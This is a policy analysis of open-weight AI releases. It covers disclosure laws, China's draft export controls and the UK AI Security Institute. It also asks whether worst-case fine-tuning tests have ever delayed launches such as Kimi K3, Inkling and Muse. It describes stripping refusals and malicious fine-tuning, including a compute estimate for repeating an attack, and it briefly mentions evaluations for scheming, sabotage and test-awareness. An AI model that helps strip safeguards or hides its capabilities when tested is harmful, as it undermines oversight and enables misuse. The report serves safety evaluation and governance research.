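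California and New York require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

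New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosures from large developers and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include this ban.

So neither state bars a release because of a bad fine-tuning result. But California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. A developer that promised to fine-tune a model before open release, and to withhold it above some score, would break the law by releasing it despite such a score. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the requirement covers. A developer can avoid even that penalty by keeping its framework vague, so the law gives developers some reason not to promise anything specific.

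The compute threshold also leaves out some important models. It is ten times the EU's threshold and at least 13 times the compute OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI wouldn't have had to publish a risk summary for that release.

### Would China's draft restrict publishing weights?

Chinese companies develop most of the strongest open-weight models, so China's rules could have more effect than America's. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of banned and restricted exports. According to China's commerce ministry, the proposal would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports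 that the draft also covers leading general-purpose models.

The ministry explained how it would treat different ways of taking AI technology abroad:

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Releases restricted AI technology as open source | Licence, close to automatic |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Licence, close to automatic |
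| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence |
| Exports AI technology for generating malware | Banned |
| Shares technology that is already public | Not covered |

The draft would therefore cover the publication of some weights but barely restrict it. The ministry says it wants to encourage open source and that developers could export in these cases almost as soon as they filed.

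The ban on malware technology is harder to interpret. Kimi K3.1 Pro can write working exploits, but it is a general-purpose model, so the ministry may not regard it as malware technology. A copy fine-tuned to produce malware seems much closer to what the ministry wants to ban. If officials classified models by what they can do after fine-tuning, a bad result in a fine-tuning test could lead to a ban instead of a nearly automatic licence. The ministry does not mention such a test in its explanation. During the interim period, exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, so a developer that runs no fine-tuning test has less reason to conclude that its model is covered.

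The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that an account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases. The requirement had begun six days earlier, so registration doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle. Moonshot and Tencent also published weights in November, while the requirement was in force.

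President Xi publicly supported open AI in July, when he called on countries to "encourage open source and openness", but he also stressed security and control in the same speech. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government hasn't yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. It could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights by legal or other means, so Webster infers that officials didn't consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. His inference assumes that they examined the models closely, which outsiders can't confirm. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also apply to open models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they focus mostly on issues like content control, intellectual property and users' rights.

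Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches China's internet closely. Hacking that threatened Chinese interests seems a more likely cause. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, similarly predicts that as open models approach the most dangerous closed ones, China may decide that they are too dangerous to release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

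Catherine Thorbecke's column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), describes the draft as a signal that Beijing could cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. This seems right, because once a licensing system exists, officials can make approval slower or stricter for a particular kind of model. A fine-tuning result showing that a Chinese model could be used to attack Chinese power grids or banks would give them a strong reason to do so.

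### What Britain's institute can demand

The UK's AI Security Institute is a research body inside a government department and has no regulatory powers, so it can't demand an unreleased model, make a developer fine-tune one, or block a launch. Companies that give it early access do so voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues reported in July 2025 that the UK had no specific framework for open weights. They expected an AI bill that year, but the government didn't introduce one.

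AISI doesn't need a developer's cooperation once the weights are public. It can download the model, remove its refusals and fine-tune it as someone misusing it might. If it finds a serious risk, it can publish its findings and warn ministers, the developer and the people who defend likely targets. It also works with its American counterpart, and the two jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026. But a developer can choose not to consult AISI before launch.

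### After the upload

Khawam argues that export controls can still be useful after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are the websites that host models, the companies that rent out computing power, and the developer's next model.

**Model hosts** can remove a download page or require users to identify themselves. This works best if it happens quickly. At the rate people were downloading gpt-oss-120b, it would have had some 700,000 downloads within a week of launch, though many of those are probably automated or repeated. After a takedown, anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere, including to sites outside the reach of the government that ordered the removal.

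Hosts can do more about altered copies, because removing them promptly makes them harder for unskilled misusers to find. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) discusses liability for hosts as one option for the US government. The threat of lawsuits would encourage hosts to remove dangerous copies, but a cautious host might also delete harmless models and ones that safety researchers need. Requiring hosts to remove only the specific copies that a government test has shown to be dangerous would avoid most of that problem and give fine-tuning results a clear use after release.

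**Cloud providers** matter most for very large models. Most people who want to run a model the size of K3.1 Pro will have to rent hardware or pay a company that hosts it. Hosting companies can add filters and logs, and a government could require them to do so when fine-tuning tests reveal serious risks. That would restore some safeguards on use by people who can't run the model themselves.

Someone renting chips to fine-tune a model is much harder to catch. Repeating the *Deep Ignorance* attack on K3.1 Pro with the same 300 million tokens would take at most about 5 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 2.8 trillion × 300 million), or 35 hours on 100 H100 chips running at 40% of peak speed. This looks like an ordinary job to a cloud provider, and inspecting what customers train would undermine the privacy that many of them pay for. Identity checks are more practical, since they deter some people and leave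 a record for investigators. Neither measure affects smaller models, which people can fine-tune on their own machines.

A government has the most influence over the developer when it comes to later versions. If officials find that a published model becomes dangerous after fine-tuning, they can press the company to let them test the next one before release, though this does not affect the weights already in circulation.

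The US government can also put a foreign developer on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to it. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote in July that more Chinese technology companies would almost certainly be added, mainly to protect investment in American models. Listing a company can make its next model harder to train by cutting off chips and software, but it doesn't stop anyone from downloading the current one. Z.ai was added in January 2025 and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

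### Should testing before release be compulsory?

None of these measures works as well as preventing a dangerous upload, which is the main argument for compulsory testing. Özcan and colleagues want governments to require safety assurances for powerful open releases, and argue that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. They would let developers release a model only as openly as it has been shown to be safe, so a model that failed the test for full release could still be shared in a more restricted way. A legal requirement would also protect careful companies from losing business to rivals that skip the tests.

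A long or unpredictable review could discourage developers from publishing open models at all. Nvidia and the Little Tech Association defended the value of these models in their campaign. The government would also need enough skilled testers. With too few, developers would have to wait, or officials would approve models after superficial tests that gave false confidence.

Hedlin opposes a ban on open weights for a different reason. He argues that if American companies stopped publishing weights, Chinese models would take over the market and the United States would lose the chance to spread better safeguards through its own releases. This is a good argument against a ban, but a much weaker one against a test that delays a few models by a month. Hedlin himself expects open-weight models to need different safety rules from closed ones.

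The objection does show that an American mandate would miss most of the strongest open-weight models if it applied only to American developers. China is better placed to close that gap, because its draft already treats some open releases as exports that need a licence. The commerce ministry could ask for a worst-case fine-tuning result before issuing a licence, at least for any model that would be the most capable open-weight model in hacking or biology. The ministry would lose some of the speed it has promised developers, but only for a few releases a year.

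The two governments might find it easier to adopt such a requirement together. Hedlin thinks they could agree on common standards more easily if both countries had leading open-weight models, since each would then be giving up something comparable. AsiaOne reports that the two governments set up a dialogue and an incident-communications channel for advanced AI in September 2026, so they at least have somewhere to discuss the requirement.

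Hedlin also proposes rewarding safety without compelling anyone. The US government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. If one of those standards were a limit on dangerous capability after fine-tuning, a developer whose model exceeded it would not be paid. This would avoid the legal dispute over licensing publication and pay developers to fix a model that failed. But a company that earns enough elsewhere could ignore the offer and publish anyway, so the offer couldn't replace a power to delay the most dangerous releases.

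## Has a published result ever delayed or changed an open-weight launch?

There is no known case of a worst-case fine-tuning test delaying or changing an open-weight launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest, because Moonshot removed hacking material from its training after measuring how good the model had become at hacking, but that measurement was not a worst-case fine-tuning test. Most of the other published results either supported a release the developer already wanted or came out after the weights were public.

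### What would count as proof

To show that a result affected a launch, an outsider needs evidence that the developer had the result before it published the weights, and then changed something about the launch, such as the date, the model version or the form of access. Someone in a position to know must also have said that the result was the reason for the change.

The last condition is necessary because launches are delayed for many reasons. OpenAI's July 2025 postponement of gpt-oss doesn't meet it, because the company mentioned safety tests but no bad score. Companies often don't explain their decisions, so a result may have changed a launch that doesn't meet the condition, even though nobody has shown the link.

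K3.1 Pro meets all three conditions reasonably well. Moonshot had the hacking scores, left security material out of the open version's training, and gave the model's growing hacking ability as the reason. But Moonshot's test included no malicious fine-tuning, and the public learned of the scores only after the change.

### The launches compared

In the table, "release supported" means the developer cited its results as grounds for releasing the model. "No visible effect" means a result existed before the weights were released, but the developer neither cited it as grounds for release nor visibly changed its plan because of it.

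| Launch | Result available before the weights | Change of plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Partners' tests of credibility and propaganda | None; OpenAI kept to its stages | Release supported |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Worst-case fine-tuning | Postponed for more testing, with no result given as the reason | Release supported |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | No government result | None | Tested only afterwards |
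| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | No government result | None | Tested only afterwards |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Refusal-removed variant and outside testing | None | Release supported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK-US hacking assessment | None | No visible effect |
| Inkling-Small, July 2026 | Same kinds of test as Inkling | None; the weights were due after testing | Release supported |
| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | Biology and chemistry benchmarks | None | Release supported |
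| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Tests under Meta's framework | Extra safety training, with no result given as the reason | Release supported |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Internal hacking test | Security material removed | Model changed |
| Hy4, November 2026 | Tencent's safety tests | Hacking data filtered, with no result given as the reason | No visible effect |

No launch in the table is graded "delayed by a result". Z.ai's GLM-5.3 might qualify, since only security partners could use the model for the first few weeks, but no public statement connects the length of that stage to a test score. The table is also incomplete, and there may be relevant cases among the many models whose weights Google, Mistral and Nvidia have published.

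CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in the same month that Moonshot released it and found it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. Anyone could already download the weights before this government test, though Moonshot may have run its own tests earlier.

### Kimi K3: a warning four days before release

Kimi K3 is the best natural experiment in the table because a government assessment came out after Moonshot offered the model as a service but before it published the weights. Moonshot opened the service on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. The assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out on 23 July.

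The two institutes ran two hacking tests, ExploitBench and "The Last Ones". ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking control through each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold and has to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' figures with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

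| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws that gave the model full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The single complete attack in ten attempts is hard to interpret, because the true success rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10%, an attacker who can try ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. As TechInformed points out, the success doesn't show how reliably K3 could attack real company networks.

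A developer could have used these numbers to argue for or against release. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking covers autonomous attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when told to and given initial access. K3 would therefore probably not have reached the High threshold.

A marginal test would have been harder for K3 to pass. K3 beat GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, by 7.8 points on ExploitBench and by six steps on the network attack. The ExploitBench lead exceeds the 5 points allowed in the earlier invented example. A model in that position would have needed a red-line analysis and a committee's approval under the policy that DeepSeek later published and then removed.

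The large gap between K3 and the American models is less reassuring than it looks. The institutes tested the American models with their service-layer guardrails off to measure their full capabilities, but ordinary attackers can only use the guarded versions. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network, so GLM-5.2 was the more relevant comparison for someone who wanted an unguarded model.

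#### What the assessment did not test

The institutes tested K3 on Moonshot's service before the weights were public, and did not fine-tune it. Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to some of their hacking tests. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, so the estimate was less certain than those for other models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes AISI's intention to compare K3 with closed models on its usual set of tests, which for GLM-5.2 had included 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. AISI planned to do this fuller comparison after the weights were out, when it could no longer affect the release.

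Training K3 on hacking might have made a large difference to its hacking scores, but removing its refusals probably would not have, since it was already cooperating. The Decoder suggests that K3's hacking was weak for its general ability because of the source of its training data. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained that way would have seen few good answers to them.

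The accusation may be wrong, but if the explanation is right, K3 lacked practice more than ability, and a misuser could supply some of that practice. Moonshot's later work is consistent with this. After much more training, the unfiltered K3.1 Pro scored nearly three times as high as K3 on the company's own exploit test. Few misusers could afford that much training, but the increase shows that K3's July score was a poor guide to what further training could add.

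The assessment also left out biology and chemistry, where fine-tuning had added the most to gpt-oss.

#### Moonshot's decision

Moonshot does not appear to have responded publicly to the assessment, and it published the weights on 27 July as planned. The newsletter item *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* describes a 47-page technical report and a licence with some new conditions, but those conditions protect Moonshot's revenue. For example, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement.

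Moonshot also had a business reason to publish on time. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve those customers.

The assessment came out on a Thursday and the weights the following Monday. That left enough time to read the results and postpone the release, but not to fine-tune a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and test it again. The weights came out about seven working days after the service opened, while the EU Code suggests 20 working days for most evaluations. Testers would have a realistic chance of influencing such a launch only if they got access before the service opened or the developer waited longer to publish the weights.

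The July assessment could have influenced Moonshot's next model, but that is only a guess. Three months later, the company measured how well K3.1 Pro could write exploits, the same kind of skill the institutes had tested in K3, and removed training material to reduce it. Moonshot said it made that decision because of what happened during its own training.

### Inkling: favourable results without the scores

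The American company Thinking Machines ran safety tests on Inkling before publishing the model's weights on 15 July 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), dated the same day, gives the company's conclusion and devotes four paragraphs to the tests. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* gives a fuller account of the reasoning. It is undated, but it describes Inkling-Small as already released, and that model came out on 30 July. Outsiders therefore couldn't read the company's reasoning until at least 15 days after the weights were published.

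#### What the company and its testers did

Thinking Machines internally tested Inkling's knowledge of weapons and hacking, its ability to apply that knowledge, and its responses to harmful requests, including requests made through images and audio. Thinking Machines said the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

Four outside organisations got early access:

- **Scale AI** looked for ways to make the model break the company's rules on general misuse.
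- **Handshake AI** tested how it treated vulnerable users, for example people at risk of suicide.
- **FAR.AI** tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- **Apollo Research** looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

Only FAR.AI's work directly addresses whether the weights would help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Thinking Machines does not say whether FAR.AI could fine-tune the model or received a copy that does not refuse requests.

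The company trained its own copies of Inkling and Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its weapons and hacking tests. It reports that they gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. It calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but training a model to comply only removes its refusals. The company's main product is a fine-tuning service, so it is a little surprising that it reports no extra training in biology or hacking. Without that training, the test it describes is milder than OpenAI's test of gpt-oss.

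The difference might not have been large, since most of OpenAI's gain in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to search the web. Thinking Machines also removed refusals, but it didn't state in its account whether the altered copies could search the web.

#### The rule it applied

Thinking Machines assessed Inkling's marginal risk and concluded that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It considered a finding that a model does not extend the frontier important but not sufficient, so it also examined whether Inkling's customisability, accessibility or handling of images and sound could make harmful abilities easier to use. Image handling deserved attention because Inkling can see laboratory work, and OpenAI had taken some comfort from gpt-oss's inability to do so.

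The company gives no fixed level of danger at which it would have withheld the weights however many similar models were available. It also leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check the marginal comparison:

- the scores on weapons and hacking, with or without refusals;
- which open-weight models it used as references on those tests, and whether it removed their refusals too;
- how large an increase would have counted as "material";
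- how much training the altered copies received.

The only safety scores Thinking Machines published are in the model card, and they measure how the model as shipped responds to harmful requests. For example, it scored 98.6% on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model declines such requests. But the company itself writes that refusals are not a durable safeguard for an open-weight release.

Its conclusion is probably still right. GLM-5.2 had been available for a month and was clearly stronger at programming, scoring 82.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, against Inkling's 63.8%. A model that trails in general ability usually trails in dangerous abilities too. But Thinking Machines doubts that the two always go together, and hopes to separate them by choosing training data carefully. If they can be separated, general benchmarks can't replace the missing scores.

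#### The wait for Inkling-Small

Thinking Machines released its two sets of weights at different times. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July that the weights of Inkling-Small would follow after testing, and they came out on 30 July. This is a rare case of a developer publicly making the release of weights depend on unfinished tests. It doesn't count as a delay caused by a result, because the company had announced the order in advance, and "testing" may have meant ordinary quality checks as well as safety tests.

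Testing the smaller model separately made sense. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small has less than a third of Inkling's parameters but beats it on several benchmarks, including a graduate-level science test (89.5% against 87.2%). Inkling-Small also runs on much cheaper hardware, so more people can misuse it. The company still reached the same conclusion in almost the same words.

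### Meta's Muse models: what opened and what stayed closed

Meta has published some of its Muse models and withheld others, so it is a good case for checking whether a result kept weights closed. Before the first Muse model appeared, Siegler quoted an Axios report that Meta wanted to keep some parts proprietary and to make sure open versions wouldn't add new levels of safety risk. Meta therefore already had both commercial and safety reasons for caution.

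Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model. In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risks acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, its own assistant. That judgment applies to a service Meta controls, so it is not approval to publish the weights. It also doesn't show that a bad result kept them closed.

#### Muse Glimmer

In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a good home computer. Its model card, reproduced in Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, compares its scores on six biology and chemistry tests with those of Kimi K3 and two models of similar size, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. That is more than Thinking Machines disclosed. Glimmer scored below K3 on all six tests, by 1.7 to 17.4 points. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats.

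For someone with a single graphics card, the relevant comparison is with the two small models rather than K3, which is more than 90 times larger than Glimmer and which few people can run. Glimmer beat both small models on two tests. Its larger lead was 4.4 points on ProtocolQA, a test of fixing laboratory protocols that OpenAI had used for gpt-oss. Glimmer scored 80.2%. OpenAI put the median expert at 42%, perhaps on a different version of the test, and the card lists no human scores, so it is unclear how worrying Glimmer's result is.

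Meta rated Glimmer's hacking risk as moderate or lower without testing it, reasoning that the model is broadly weaker than the first Muse Spark, which had received that rating. The card does not describe any fine-tuning to remove refusals or add dangerous skills.

#### Muse Spark Open

According to Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, Meta promised on 10 August to open Muse Spark 1.2. Meta released the weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open. Nolan gives no target date for the release, so there is no reason to call the nine-week gap a postponement.

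Meta added safety training before releasing the model because open weights carry their own risks, according to its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The company presents this as a precaution and does not connect it to a bad score. Safety training is also the easiest safeguard for someone misusing the model to undo. On release day, PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) announced software for fine-tuning the model. Honest developers need this software, but people who want to misuse the model can use it too.

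Meta says that Muse Spark Open met the release thresholds in the company's framework. In the announcement, Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon", so at least part of the evidence was due to become public after the weights. The announcement doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning.

#### The models Meta kept

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 as a service on 2 September. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that the company hadn't decided whether to publish its weights. Six weeks later, Meta released the weights of the older version 1.2. At that time it wanted to keep an even more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance.

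Muse Wonder is the closest case here to a model withheld for safety, but "security" could refer to misuse by others or to protecting Meta's own technology. Wang is not reported to have cited a test result.

### Telling safety apart from other reasons

Meta released a model's weights after it had something better to sell. A company would do this to protect its revenue, but also to limit marginal risk, because an older model adds less to what people can already download. The pattern of releases isn't enough to tell which reason Meta acted on.

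Constantin notes that the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, so EU law gave Meta little reason to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3.

A delay for technical reasons can also look like a delay for safety reasons. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss once for a research result and once for safety tests. If Altman had written only "we need more time" on both occasions, outsiders could not have told the two kinds of delay apart.

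A case would be more informative if safety and profit favored different decisions. For example, a developer might stop selling a model, leaving its weights with little commercial value. If the company normally opens its retired models but keeps this one closed, and says that a fine-tuned copy crossed its threshold, the safety explanation is much more believable. The same is true if a company postpones the launch of its strongest open model while a rival is about to overtake it. None of the launches in the table provides such clear evidence.

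### What the public doesn't see

The public record could easily understate how much tests matter, because there is little evidence of models that developers quietly drop. Suppose developers test ten models, find two too dangerous, and shelve them without an announcement. The public would see only the eight that launched, all with favourable results, and it would look as though models never fail the tests.

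Current disclosure rules don't correct for this, because the EU's Model Reports and the model cards in DeepSeek's policy cover only released models.

Companies also choose what to publish about the models they release. A developer with ten results can describe the six that favour release in detail and cover the other four in a sentence. Thinking Machines may have had no unfavourable results, but its account of Inkling would look much the same if it had a few. Moonshot is a partial exception because it disclosed an unflattering result about how much hacking skill K3.1 Pro kept after the removal.

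Tests may also lead developers to change a model long before launch. A developer that checks its model every few weeks during training can notice a dangerous skill early, remove some of the training data and continue. If the model then passes the final test, there is no delay to report. Moonshot made its change to K3.1 Pro during training, and outsiders know about it only because Moonshot described it. Other developers may have made similar changes without disclosing them.

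However, companies also have a reason to publicize delays caused by safety tests. Such a delay suggests that a company takes its promises seriously, and it may please regulators. OpenAI, for example, was open about its July 2025 delay. If bad fine-tuning results often delayed launches, at least one company would probably have said so by now. The same incentive could lead a company to describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure, which is another reason to require a stated link between a delay and a particular result.

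A company can more easily keep a delay secret if it never announced the model. Once it has promised to release the weights by a certain date, as Moonshot did with K3, people notice if it doesn't.

### Should anyone have expected a failure?

Another reading of the record is that the models passed because they weren't very dangerous by their developers' standards. Thinking Machines says Inkling isn't the strongest model available. Meta says Muse Glimmer is too weak to count as "frontier AI" under its framework. OpenAI had good reason to expect gpt-oss to do no better than o3. When a developer compares a model with stronger ones that people can already use, a pass is the normal result and is almost no evidence of what the developer would have done after a failure.

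The record is only weak evidence on whether developers act on their test results. In nine of the launches in the table, some result was available before the weights, and in eight of those it caused no known change. As a rough calculation, if every developer would have delayed or changed a launch after a bad result, and each launch had a 5% chance of producing one, all eight would still have gone ahead unchanged about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). If developers ignored their tests, all eight would certainly have gone ahead unchanged. That outcome is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if developers ignore their tests as if they act on them.

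If each test had a 50% chance of a bad result, eight unchanged launches would be very strong evidence that developers ignore their tests, because developers who acted on the results would leave all eight unchanged only 0.4% of the time. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how close the models were to a reasonable limit. For Inkling and Muse Glimmer, a 5% chance of a bad result seems about right, or even too high.

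It seems too low for Moonshot's two models. K3 was ahead of the strongest open-weight model that the institutes compared it with, and the unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have been ahead of DeepSeek's model on Moonshot's test, so neither was certain to pass a marginal test against other open weights. Moonshot released K3 on schedule but changed K3.1 Pro. It had announced a date for K3's weights before the institutes published anything. Moonshot's own staff found the problem with K3.1 Pro during training, when they could still fix it without missing a deadline.
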